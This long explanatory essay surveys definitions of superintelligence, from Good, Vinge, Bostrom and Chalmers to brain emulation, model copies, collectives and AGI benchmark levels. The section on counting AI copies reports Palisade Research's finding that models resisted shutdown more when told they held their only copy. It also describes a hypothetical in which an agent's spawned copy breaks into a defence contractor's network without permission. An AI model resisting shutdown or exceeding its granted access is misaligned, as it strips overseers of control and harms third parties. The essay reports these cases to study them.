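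Chalmers gives two arguments that there will be AI within centuries. One is that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate, and the emulation would be an AI. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster. Roger Penrose has objected that the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary computation can reproduce. Chalmers answers that engineers could then build a system that uses the same processes. His conclusion that there will be AI would still hold, but such a system would depend on its physical make-up and could not simply be moved to another computer. This is a problem for the view that a program can be the superintelligence.

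The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people make the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Machine learning probably is, because people who find a learning algorithm that reaches human level can then improve it or run it for longer. Chalmers expects the step from AI to AI+ to take decades at most.

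The last step comes from Good. If the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its designer, and is a proportionately better designer as a result, it can build a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. If every generation does the same, the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original designer. The argument assumes that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis.

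Diminishing returns would break it, and he considers this perhaps the most serious structural objection. A 10% gain might lead to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The total gain would then never exceed about 21%, however many generations there were, so there would be AI+ but no AI++.

Chalmers replies that small differences in ability can make large differences to what people design. Alan Turing's ability exceeded an average person's only modestly in absolute terms, yet he designed a computer, when an average person would have designed nothing important. Chalmers adds that even a limited gain in intelligence, combined with a large gain in speed, would have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

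The Turing example offers only limited support for the proportionality thesis. It shows that a small advantage can have a large effect once, but the thesis requires this to keep happening as the easy improvements run out. A computer was also not more intelligent than Turing. METR's finding that AI agents had sped up Anthropic's research by late 2026 is more direct evidence that AI can help to improve AI, but it covers too short a period to show whether returns will diminish. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was motivational, with people or AI systems deciding not to build the next generation.

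Chalmers also considered the possibility that intelligence is not a single thing. The argument still works for any ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, and for whatever else improves along with it. He thought calculation might correlate well with a measure of intelligence, and wisdom less well. A series of ever better programmers could therefore end in a system that is AI++ at software and science but doesn't meet a definition that includes "general wisdom".

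### An emulated brain

Chalmers's first argument relies on whole brain emulation, which is also the hardest case for separating brains from programs. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the brain, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer convincingly. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or report that it had none.

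To emulate a brain, researchers have to record the activity of neurons in a living brain, map how those neurons connect, and build a model that reproduces the activity and can control a real or virtual body. Mapping the connections destroys the brain. After death, technicians preserve it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons from one slice to the next to produce a wiring diagram, called a connectome.

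By late 2026, scientists had complete connectomes only for very small animals. In September, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the largest so far, a map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reports that the map contains over 166,000 neurons. The best human sample that Zanichelli and colleagues report is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of a brain. People had fully checked the tracing of only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

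The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to around $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At that price, reconstructing the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects about $1 per neuron by 2030 and gives a budget of $100 billion for a human connectome, which a government could afford.

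Money would not solve the other half of the problem, which is recording neurons' activity. A scan can take as long as needed because dead tissue can be preserved, but recording has to happen while the animal is alive. No one has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once with each cell distinguishable, even in a worm. For large brains, researchers will have to infer what the neurons do from how they look and connect, and they don't yet know how to do this. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports that scientists now expect human brain emulation to happen, but probably not for a few decades.

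Attempts to copy a brain into software still leave out a great deal, even for a fly. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fruit fly that walked, cleaned its antennae and ate, and said it had "uploaded" a fly. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the brain model had about 140,000 simplified neurons, wired according to a real connectome, and exchanged signals with a simulated body every 15 milliseconds. But the team chose by hand how strongly particular brain signals would affect the body, and the walking came from separate software that had learned to imitate real flies. The model largely left out learning, hunger and hormones.

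Critics doubted that the fly's wiring contributed much to its behavior. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the biologist Bing Wen Brunton and her team got a virtual fly body to walk by connecting it to a worm's nervous system, of about 300 neurons, and training an artificial network to translate between the two. Philip Shiu of Eon conceded that his company's fly was not a "full blown copy". In September, after hobbyists had used the new Google map to make flies play video games, Mineault (2026) wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". He pointed out that a connectome gives the number of connections between two neurons but not their strength or how long signals take to cross them.

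By the test of internal causes, the virtual fly is part emulation and part imitation, because only its response to sugar, not its gait, depends on a model of the fly's own circuits.

The definitions differ on whether a working human emulation would be an enhanced person or an artificial system, and on whether a very fast copy of an ordinary person would be superintelligent.

| Definition | What an upload is | An average person's upload, running a thousand times faster |
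|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1998 | An intellect, and it makes no difference which kind | Weak superintelligence |
| Chalmers | Artificial ("human-based AI") | AI, but not AI+, because speed doesn't count |
| Genewein and colleagues | Presumably artificial, since it is digital | Not an ASI, because it would not outperform large groups of experts |

Good requires a machine to surpass any man, however clever. An upload is a machine, but if it is also still the person it came from, it belongs to the group that the machine has to surpass. Uploading the world's best mathematician and running her at high speed would then raise the standard that every other machine has to meet.

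Bostrom counted uploading as a way of enhancing people, which assumes that the person survives it. That is far from obvious when the process begins with slicing up a dead brain. Two copies could also run at once, and they can't both be the same person as the original without being the same person as each other. A test of ability can't settle whether the person survives. To describe what an upload can do, though, it seems better to call it a program, because an operator can copy, pause and move it, which nobody could do to the brain.

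### One model, a million copies

Copying also makes it unclear what "superintelligent" refers to when the word is applied to ordinary AI systems. A company may run a million copies of one model, each in a separate conversation and many with search engines, programming tools and notes from earlier sessions. Someone who calls the model superintelligent could mean the weights, one running copy, a copy with its tools and memory, or all the copies together.

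Lawyers face a version of this problem when an AI agent causes harm. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a man who lets Claude improve his home internet connection. It starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult models from other companies, and one of them connects to a defence contractor's network without permission. To count the AI actors involved, they treat whatever shares a coherent set of goals as one actor, because a penalty deters only something whose goals it obstructs. They compare two pairs of twins. In one, Betty cares nothing for Anna, so punishing Anna will not change how Betty behaves. In the other, both twins are content as long as either succeeds, so the law has to treat them as a single agent and punish both.

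Some evidence suggests that this line falls in different places for different models. Palisade Research, which studies risky AI behaviour, found that models that already resisted shutdown did so more when they were told in the prompt that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that at least some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies.

A shared goal doesn't make a group superintelligent, because superintelligence is about ability and a group that shares a goal can still be incompetent. But a shared goal does distinguish a million copies of a program working on one problem from a million copies answering unrelated customers. The second group has no joint ability worth measuring, since no copy knows what the others are doing.

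"The model" most naturally means the weights, because all the copies share them. A file of weights does nothing until a computer runs it, so any test of the weights is a test of a running system, and the result depends on how much time, computing power and equipment the tester provides.

A single copy without tools can rely only on its own computation, and it keeps nothing when the session ends. With tools it can do much more, but some of them raise the same problem as a person with an AI assistant. A copy that can open a chess engine will beat any human at chess, although the engine does the playing. Search engines and calculators are less of a problem, because the human experts the program is compared with have them too.

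Adding copies helps most when answers are easy to check. Suppose a single attempt to prove some theorem has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. If 100,000 copies each make an independent attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99.995%, and a proof-checking program can pick out the one that worked. But copies of the same model are never fully independent. They share the same weaknesses, and if the chance of success is zero, a million copies will all fail. Many problems also have no equivalent of a proof checker. A hundred thousand pieces of advice about whether to go to war are of little use unless somebody can recognise the good ones, and Ashby's amplifier had the same limit.

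Whether a frontier model of late 2026 counts as superintelligent depends on what is taken to be the bearer of the intelligence. One restricted standard, of the kind Bostrom allowed, is "mathematical superintelligence", meaning much better than the best human mathematicians. Genewein and colleagues list some of what AI had done by then in very expensive runs. One batch produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, and other runs constructed a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. There is a good case that the model meets the standard if the bearer is everything that takes part in such a run, but a much weaker case if the bearer is one copy with no tools and one attempt, even though the weights may be the same.

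Running more copies of a program helps less when the standard is superintelligence in practically every field. The copies can hold a million conversations at once, but this doesn't make any single conversation more tactful, and every copy shares any weakness in the weights. A frontier model would probably fail this standard whether one counted a single copy or all of them together.

Copies of a later model might qualify as superintelligent only as a group, and then the definitions would disagree. Genewein and colleagues say that a single ASI may consist of millions of copies. Bostrom accepted a network of computers as an intellect but rejected a company. A million copies that divide up the work, check one another's results and report to a coordinating copy have something in common with both a network and a company.

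## The physical machine, the network and the organisation

One of the oldest definitions of superintelligence identifies it with the physical machine that a program runs on. I. J. Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good, who had worked with Alan Turing as a wartime codebreaker, offered no blueprint for the machine, but he had a fairly clear idea of what it would be like.

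### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Good expected the machine to be a very large artificial neural network. He put the number of neurons in the human cortex at about five billion (recent counts are nearer 16 billion), each with thousands of connections. Computers might come to send pulses a million times faster than neurons do, but he doubted that speed alone would compensate for the number of parts the brain has working at once. The machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with millions of units operating at the same time.

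His main reason was memory. He estimated that nobody can learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, and computers could already store that many. The hard part was finding the right one quickly. Neurons are too slow to go through memories one by one, so he concluded that the brain must search them all at once, just as someone can ask a whole audience whether there is a doctor in the house without questioning each person.

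Good suggested fitting many of the units with tiny short-range radios to provide enough connections. Two units tuned to nearly the same frequency would be connected, and more accurate tuning would make the connection stronger. Rewarding the machine would improve the tuning, so the machine could learn from experience somewhat as a child does. He admitted that so much parallelism might be unnecessary. Neurons are unreliable, so the brain may duplicate a lot of work to guard against errors, and a machine with reliable parts could perhaps duplicate less. Nobody adopted the radios, but today's frontier models are large neural networks running on highly parallel chips, so the general design was a good guess. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine before 2000, which was too optimistic.

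Good also tried to work out whether the machine would be worth its price. At ten dollars per artificial neuron, simulating a whole brain would cost about $100 billion. He compared this with an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world. An ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, or a "megakeynes", although he noted that "the sign is uncertain" because the machine might make the human race redundant. He doubted that anyone would raise more than a thousandth of a keynes, or £100 million. At the exchange rate of the time, that was less than a three-hundredth of the cost.

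The computing expert B. V. Bowden said on television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a human-level machine would be uneconomical. But he thought that if people could build one, they could probably get ultraintelligence for twice the money, though he did not explain that figure.

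Bowden had also overlooked the intelligence explosion that would follow once an ultraintelligent machine began to design better machines. Good argued that this explosion would make the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Bostrom repeated the claim about the last invention in his 1998 mailing-list answer, but left out the condition.

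### What the word "machine" rules out

Good's argument depends on the word "machine", because a machine that designs better machines is improving its own kind. An enhanced person could design the same machines without making themselves or other people any more intelligent.

In the comments on *SRG 4*, another set of notes from the reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book, someone replaced "machine" with "person" in Good's definition and asked whether the argument still worked. On this version, an ultraintelligent person would be better than anyone else at improving people, and so could produce better people. One commenter replied that even somebody far more intelligent than the mathematician John von Neumann would not have time to master every field. Another imagined an ultraintelligent wasp that could surpass every other wasp at everything wasps do but still could not build a simple computer,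 let alone a greater intelligence.

The wasp objection is stronger against the rewritten version than against the original. By the time an ultraintelligent machine exists, people will have designed one, so a machine that is better than people at designing machines can presumably design another. But people have never designed a more intelligent person, so someone who is better at it than everyone else might still be unable to do it.

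The word "machine" also makes Good's definition narrower than Bostrom's, which refers to "an intellect" instead. Good noted that a whale has about three times as many neurons as a human being, and joked that some whales might be ultraintelligent. If one were, it would be a superintelligence under Bostrom's definition but not an ultraintelligent machine. The same is true of a person with a genetically improved brain.

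Good allowed, however, that early models might use DNA instead of electronics, and he wondered whether a machine with chemical artificial neurons could feel pain. He also accepted that a machine could change a great deal and still be the same machine. In one science-fiction story, a machine refuses to design its successor because it does not want to lose its job. Good answered that the machine could instead add new equipment to itself until it was unrecognisable.

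### Vinge's four routes

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, listed four ways technology might produce superhuman intelligence, which he did not tie to machines. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Bostrom's book has five routes, according to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, and they match Vinge's fairly closely.

| Vinge, 1993 | What would be superhuman | Nearest route in Bostrom, 2014 |
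|---|---|---|
| Computers that are "awake" | The computer | Artificial intelligence; whole brain emulation |
| Large computer networks that "wake up" | The network together with its users | Networks and organisations |
| Very intimate links between people and computers | The user | Brain–computer interfaces |
| Biological improvement of the human intellect | The person | Biological cognition |

Vinge thought any of the four could become the first greater-than-human intelligence, and he expected much the same runaway progress to follow whichever it was. He was probably more hopeful about the human routes than most people who wrote about AI. He called networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification", a name close to the one Ashby had given his device. He thought they might well be easier than AI because humans have already solved the hardest problems of development. He wrote in 1993 that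 a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test.

Vinge's references to computers and networks waking up suggest that he wanted more than performance. If hardware became very powerful but nothing ever woke up, he expected a golden age of technology and then an end to progress. Bostrom's definition could apply to that hardware if it performed well enough. Vinge also anticipated Bostrom's distinction between weak and strong superintelligence, including the example of the dog.

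Vinge thought that strongly superhuman beings would exchange information much faster than speech allows. They might copy and merge parts of themselves, and a single self might grow or shrink to suit the problem. It would then make little sense to ask which brain or computer was the superintelligent one. He tentatively suggested that the speed of the connection might determine where one self ends and another begins. By that measure, the two halves of a human brain would form a single mind because about 200 million nerve fibres connect them, whereas two people talking would still have separate minds.

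### Neurons in a dish

Bostrom's examples of what a superintelligence might consist of include "cultured cortical tissue", meaning brain cells grown in a laboratory. This example is hard to classify as either a brain or a device.

In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues, many of them at the Melbourne company Cortical Labs, reported that about 800,000 human or mouse neurons, grown on a chip covered with electrodes, had learned to play a version of the video game Pong. Pulses at certain electrodes indicated where the ball was, and the neurons' activity in other areas moved the paddle up or down. The cells received a brief, regular signal when the paddle hit the ball and several seconds of random stimulation when it missed. Based on a theory of how brains work, the team expected the neurons to change their activity to make their input more predictable. Rallies became longer after the first five minutes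 of play, and cultures that got no feedback did not improve.

The cultures were still very bad at Pong. The paper's title nevertheless called them sentient, and other scientists published an objection to that claim the next year.

A group at Indiana University reported a different experiment in 2023, using a brain organoid, a small ball of human brain tissue grown from stem cells. They converted 240 recordings of eight men pronouncing Japanese vowels into electrical pulses, applied these to the organoid, and used an ordinary computer algorithm to identify the speaker from its response. Accuracy rose from about 51% to 78% after two days of training. A drug that blocks changes in the connections between neurons prevented the improvement, which suggests that the tissue itself had learned. But random guessing would be right only one time in eight, so the system was already well above chance before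 training, and some of its accuracy came from the algorithm.

Neither experiment came close to superintelligence. A human brain has about 100,000 times as many neurons as the Pong culture. But both experiments show that living tissue outside a body can learn a task, which gives Bostrom's example some experimental support.

A culture like this is brain tissue, but it seems more accurate to call it a device. Technicians build it for a purpose, attach it to a computer and decide what its signals mean. It has never been part of a person, so they aren't enhancing anyone's intelligence. It would be artificial but not digital, so it would lack the main advantages of a program. Nobody can copy a trained culture or store it as a file, and when the cells die, whatever they learned is lost. An ASI made of tissue would satisfy Bostrom's definition as easily as one made of chips, and could probably satisfy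 Good's, since he was willing to consider chemical neurons.

### Bodies and physical tasks

Good's machine has to surpass people only in intellectual activities, and Bostrom's 2014 wording refers to cognitive performance. Under either definition, a machine could qualify without being able to do any physical task. Genewein and colleagues are less consistent, because they judge AGI on "cognitive" tasks but say that an ASI must be superhuman at virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. Taken literally, this would include physical work such as plumbing, and an AGI could become an ASI only by acquiring a body. They probably didn't intend this, since they leave predictions about robotics out of their report.

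The usual reason for excluding physical tasks is that a body is not part of intelligence. A physicist who becomes paralysed is no less intelligent. But physical skill also depends on the brain. A concert pianist's hands are much like other people's, and most of what makes the pianist exceptional is in the brain. I. J. Good thought that a baby's ability to become familiar with objects and sounds was more remarkable than anything later in its intellectual development. He expected most of the struggle to be in building a machine as intelligent as an ape.

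A machine might also need a body to become intelligent, even if no test requires one. I. J. Good thought a machine would be easier to teach if it were partly a robot, because a robot's activity is concrete. Bostrom argued in a 1997 draft that no particular sense is essential, since people born blind or deaf can be as intelligent as anyone else. Large language models have since become quite capable by learning from text alone, which supports his argument, although the people who wrote the text had bodies.

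General models can also control robots. RT-2, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, was trained on text and images from the web and on recordings of robots at work. It produced the robot's movements as strings of numbers, the same way it produced words. This let it apply what it had learned from the web, for example to pick out an object that no robot in its training data had handled. It succeeded in 62% of trials in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for its predecessor. Models have improved a great deal since then, and by late 2026 they could operate humanoid robots. A definition that required superhuman skill at practically all physical work would still exclude them all.

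Physical work is a problem for definitions that require speed. Genewein and colleagues want an ASI to finish its tasks perhaps ten times faster than groups of experts, but they also say that manufacturing and physical experiments cannot be sped up arbitrarily. A drug trial that has to follow its patients for five years would take a superintelligence five years too. It is probably more sensible to test the thinking that goes into physical work. By that test, a system that could plan an operation better than any surgeon, and tell the surgeon what to do when something went wrong, would be superhuman at surgery even if it could not perform the operation.

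### Companies and the scientific community

A research institute has many people who can do physical work, and it knows more than any one of them. Bostrom objected to counting such groups as superintelligences because they are not intellects and because they do badly at tasks such as live conversation. The second objection is not very convincing, because an institute can appoint a spokesperson. A group that can give each task to whichever member does it best should rarely do much worse than that member. Genewein and colleagues likewise use "collective" to mean the best that a well-coordinated group could achieve, even if that requires leaving everything to one person.

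However, leaving a task to the best member does not make the group better than that member, and Bostrom's definition requires a superintelligence to be much better than the best human brains. Groups manage this when the work divides into parts. A company can design a modern airliner, which no engineer could do alone. Chess is harder to divide. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who had expert advisers and chose each move by vote.

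*Superminds Test* (2026), which examines whether large societies of AI agents are collectively intelligent, gives a formula for the comparison:

g(f₁, …, fₙ, I) > max fᵢ(x)

Here fᵢ(x) is how well member i does alone on task x, and g is how well the group does when its members interact in a given way, denoted I. If three members would score 60, 70 and 80 alone, the group has to score more than 80. Adding members does not guarantee this, since they might never read one another's work.

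An institute would easily pass this test on a large engineering project but would probably fail it on writing a novel. To count as a superintelligence, it would have to pass by a wide margin in practically every field, and no existing organisation comes close. This argument is better than either of Bostrom's because it holds even if a group can be an intellect and can delegate any task.

It is also unclear how much more intelligent a group becomes as it grows. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter used several lists of important advances to estimate that the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists grew by about as much, so total output would have stayed flat. The commenter blamed poor organisation, since nobody can read most of what scientists publish. Others replied that earlier scientists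 had made the easy discoveries. One who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said that the experiments worth publishing had gone from fairly simple to extremely difficult within a few years. The estimate is informal, and lists of important advances may well neglect recent work. But if it is even roughly right, the scientific community's ability to do science grew much less than its size.

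Whether a group can be an intellect depends partly on how unified it is. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) contrasts a well-organised, synchronised team, which people naturally treat as a single agent, with a random assortment of individuals who each do their own thing. The scientific community is closer to the random assortment. A company is more unified, but its employees have their own careers and families, and an executive may turn down a profitable plan for fear of being sued. Neither meets Vinge's standard of connection speed, because their members communicate mostly by talking and writing.

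Bostrom later became more willing to count groups. According to *SRG 4*, his 2014 book accepts that a large connected system of people might become superintelligent, with help from faster communication, better incentives and less bureaucracy, and it names the internet as a candidate. But AISafety.info, a website that explains AI safety to newcomers, notes that he reserves the term "collective superintelligence" for systems much more powerful than current human groups.

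In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that intelligence has always been collective. They attribute earlier leaps in intelligence to new ways of combining minds, such as language and writing, rather than to better individual brains. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounts did for the economy, and write that the system "was functionally more intelligent than he was".

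The scribe's case is a good example of a system doing something that none of its members understands. But the accounts dealt only with grain, while the scribe could also haggle, tell stories and bring up children. Calling the system more intelligent than the scribe ignores breadth of ability, as would calling a chess program more intelligent than its human opponent.

They also cite research on reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. These models often write something like an argument between several people, in which one proposes an idea and another questions it. Encouraging this made the models more accurate, and models that researchers rewarded only for correct answers came to do it more. This is reasonable evidence that disagreement helps reasoning, but it does not show that a group of people is an intellect, because a single person can also argue both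 sides of a question.

Evans and colleagues expect future intelligence to come from shifting mixtures of people and AI agents. One person might direct many agents, one agent might serve many people, and everyone might move between groups several times a day. An agent with a difficult task could copy itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results. A group like this could far exceed human performance at the task it formed to do, but it might break up before anyone could test it in practically every field.

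## Better than whom, at what, and by how much

Suppose a team of AI agents forms for one afternoon and designs a better battery than any engineer could. It has outperformed every individual in the field, but perhaps not the battery industry as a whole. Definitions of superintelligence differ on whom the team would have to outperform to qualify, how many other tasks it would have to do well, and how far ahead it would have to be.

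### From the median person to the best one

The lowest standard in common use is the median person. Genewein and colleagues define AGI as median human performance on most cognitive tasks. Other researchers prefer a comparison with people who have more schooling. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult", and in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. None of them would call a system superintelligent just for meeting these standards. But Bostrom's 2014 wording requires a superintelligence to greatly exceed "humans", and if that means typical humans, his baseline is similar.

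*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compares AI systems with people on a scale that runs from the unskilled to the best in the world. Each level has a narrow version, for systems that do one kind of task, and a general version.

| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow example |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems |
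| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly |
| 4: Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | Stockfish |

Level 4 was "Virtuoso" until Morris and colleagues renamed it in 2025. The general version of Level 5 is ASI.

The percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill being tested. Genewein and colleagues equate their AGI with the general version of Level 2 (Competent), but the two standards can differ greatly. The median person cannot read Portuguese, so a system that knows a few words of it does better than the median person. To be Competent, it would have to read Portuguese as well as a typical person who knows the language.

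The step from Level 4 to Level 5 is larger than it looks. If a million people have a skill, ten thousand of them are at or above the 99th percentile, and a Level 5 system has to outperform them all. It also has to outperform different people at different tasks, since the best tax lawyer is not the best composer, and this is much harder than being more capable overall than any one person. Genewein and colleagues say that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks, but never above it, would arguably already be a form of superintelligence. Presumably this is because no human is an expert at everything.

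Level 5 does not specify a margin. A system that narrowly beat every champion would be an ASI on this scale, but it would not be "much smarter" than the best human brains, as Bostrom requires. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 with two wins, one loss and three draws, but it is rated Level 4, which suggests that a narrow win may not be enough in practice.

Checking that a system beats everyone is also difficult. Burnell and colleagues propose giving people and AI systems the same tests of ten mental faculties, such as reasoning, memory and social cognition, and working out what percentage of the people each system outperforms. They considered requiring a system to match the best score in the sample, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. The best of a thousand people is only about a one-in-a-thousand performer, and millions of adults are at least that good. Rankings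 identify the best chess player, but there are no such rankings for skills like comforting a bereaved friend.

### Tens of thousands of experts

Genewein and colleagues compare ASI with groups, so they don't have to identify the best individual humans. Their ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and textbooks of 2010, and it should take perhaps a tenth of the time. A group of 20,000 would put in 200,000 person-years of work, and the ASI would have to do better in one year. A group this size is comparable to a large corporation or an entire specialised research field.

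The 2010 date keeps the standard from rising as people's tools improve. Without it, in the extreme case, no system could pass, because people could match any ASI by building one themselves and giving it the task. Experts with 2010 technology have search engines and spreadsheets but no large language models. Genewein and colleagues assume that ten years would not be long enough for these experts to build an ASI first. The choice of 2010 seems fairly arbitrary, but any fixed date before modern AI would work.

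The disadvantage is that nobody can run this comparison. One can only estimate what such a group would have achieved, perhaps from the problems that a research field failed to solve over a decade. But real fields are poorly coordinated and rarely put everyone on the same problem, so this method underestimates what the imaginary group could do.

Genewein and colleagues also describe a "human obsolescence" definition that does not depend on a date. It counts a system as an ASI if the system performs virtually the same with or without the help of a large group of people. Chess engines come close to meeting this definition at chess, although a person can still occasionally correct Stockfish when it evaluates a drawn position as winning.

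They rejected this definition partly because it may set a much higher standard, since people using AI might still be useful long after a system had overtaken unaided groups. They also thought it would mislead people, because an ASI would still need humans to tell it which results they found useful and worthwhile, even if they had no thinking left to contribute. That seems a better reason to change the name than to drop the test, which researchers can practically run in small versions. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled experiments of roughly this kind, which compared people and AI with combinations of the two.

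The highest standard compares a system with all of humanity. Bostrom's 2014 book includes a graph of machine intelligence growing over time. *Superintelligence 6* (2014), another set of reading-group notes, describes a single system on that graph passing human level, later matching the whole of human civilisation, and only then reaching "strong superintelligence". Civilisation is harder to match than 20,000 experts because it works on everything at once. A system might beat the experts at any one problem and still lack the computing power to replace every laboratory, court and newspaper at the same time.

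### Faster, more numerous or better

In 1998 Bostrom divided superintelligence into weak, which is only faster than a human brain, and strong, which is also better in quality. His 2014 book has three forms instead, which *Superintelligence 5* summarises:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and is especially good at work that divides into parts.
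- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice.

The same notes compare them to bakers, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better cakes.

Speed is the easiest advantage to quantify. A year has 8,766 hours, so a mind running at 1,000 times human speed could do a year of thinking in eight hours and 46 minutes. It could do the thinking of a forty-year career in about two weeks.

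A mind that thought a thousand times faster than a human would still have to wait for the rest of the world. Even at the speed of light, a signal takes about 0.13 seconds to reach the far side of the Earth and return, which would feel like more than two minutes to this mind. Sandberg (2018) pointed out that computing is still far from its physical limits, whereas communication already runs at its maximum speed and large machinery responds slowly. If a tenth of a project is spent waiting for experiments and deliveries, doing the rest a thousand times faster makes the whole project only 9.9 times faster, just short of the tenfold speed-up that Genewein and colleagues suggest.

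A fast mind has some advantages over a large group. It loses no time to meetings, and it can do tasks in which each step depends on the last. *Superintelligence 5* suggests that it could therefore do anything a comparable group could, except perhaps work that benefits from people's different knowledge and approaches. But a mind sped up 1,000 times does only a thousand years of work in a year, far less than the groups that Genewein and colleagues have in mind. To do 200,000 years' worth in that time, it would have to be another 200 times faster.

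### The accelerated dog

The best-known argument that speed cannot replace quality is that speeding up a dog's brain, by any amount, would not make it equivalent to a human one. If some possible mind is as far above people as people are above dogs, speeding up a human brain would not make it equivalent to that mind either.

In 1997 Bostrom asked the members of a mailing list whether a human brain, or a dog's, would become a superintelligence if it ran fast enough. Sandberg (1997) replied that speed lets a mind solve more problems in a given time but doesn't make it better at finding good solutions. An uploaded dog would remain a dog even if it lived for millennia. Hal Finney, whom Hara Ra (1997) quoted in the same discussion, had argued that an average person would never arrive at general relativity, no matter how long they thought. Yudkowsky (1997) answered yes if intelligence meant processing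 power and no if it meant what he called "smartness".

Bostrom (1997) had himself suggested, in *Genius dogs*, how greater speed could be enough for superintelligence. A universal Turing machine is a simple imaginary computer that can carry out any computation by reading and writing symbols according to fixed rules. A person with enough scrap paper, time and patience could follow those rules by hand, so if a superintelligent mind is a computation, an ordinary person could work through it. He also sketched a way for dogs to do the same.

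Someone objected in another reply that this assumes a superintelligent program already exists, when the interesting question is how hard it would be to write one. Bostrom agreed that the scheme would be useless in practice and that only the whole system would be superintelligent, not the individual dogs. If a program needs a hundred billion steps to produce one word, as a large language model may, a person doing one step a second would take over 3,000 years per word. A person working 1,000 times faster would still take about three years per word, and would not need to understand any of it.

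However, the Turing-machine argument reveals a weakness in the dog comparison. Unlike dogs, people can follow written instructions, take notes and invent new methods. A sped-up person could use the extra time to learn, so perhaps dogs are below a threshold that people have already crossed. The comparison works only if there are further thresholds above people, and it does not show that there are any.

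Chess offers a partial test of whether extra thinking time can make up for a difference in ability between two people. In a simultaneous exhibition, a grandmaster might play thirty amateurs at once, so each amateur has about thirty times as long to think about a move. The grandmaster usually still wins most of the games, so thirty times the thinking time is not enough to close a fairly ordinary gap in ability. A thousandfold speed-up that lasted for years would be a stronger test, because the amateur could study for what felt like centuries. But many people study chess for decades without becoming grandmasters, so it is far from certain that this would close the gap.

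Bostrom's book partly avoids the problem by distinguishing direct from indirect reach. The three forms differ in direct reach because they are good at different tasks, but they have the same indirect reach because each could eventually create the other two. A definition of superintelligence has to use direct reach. Otherwise ordinary people would count as superintelligent once they could build a superintelligence, a loophole that the 2010 date closes.

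### Which tasks count

Bostrom's phrase "virtually all domains of interest" does not specify whose interest counts. Morris and colleagues would choose tasks that people value in real life, including for social or artistic reasons, and would not require physical tasks. They did not list the tasks or decide what proportion a system must pass. They expected the proportion to be very high but probably below 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything.

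They did propose that testers should keep adding new tasks. If a system went on passing most of them, any remaining failures would eventually be too obscure to matter. This is a sensible way to settle whose interest decides which tasks matter, because it lets people who are trying to make the system fail choose them. If an engineer's list had two hundred software tasks and three about friendship, a system that could only program would pass nearly all of it, but a sceptical tester would test friendship first.

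Burnell and colleagues test ten faculties instead of a long list of tasks. They hypothesise that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten will be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do. A set of ten faculties is much harder to pad than a list of tasks. But when the paper came out in March 2026, good tests did not exist for all of them, and there were large gaps in learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking).

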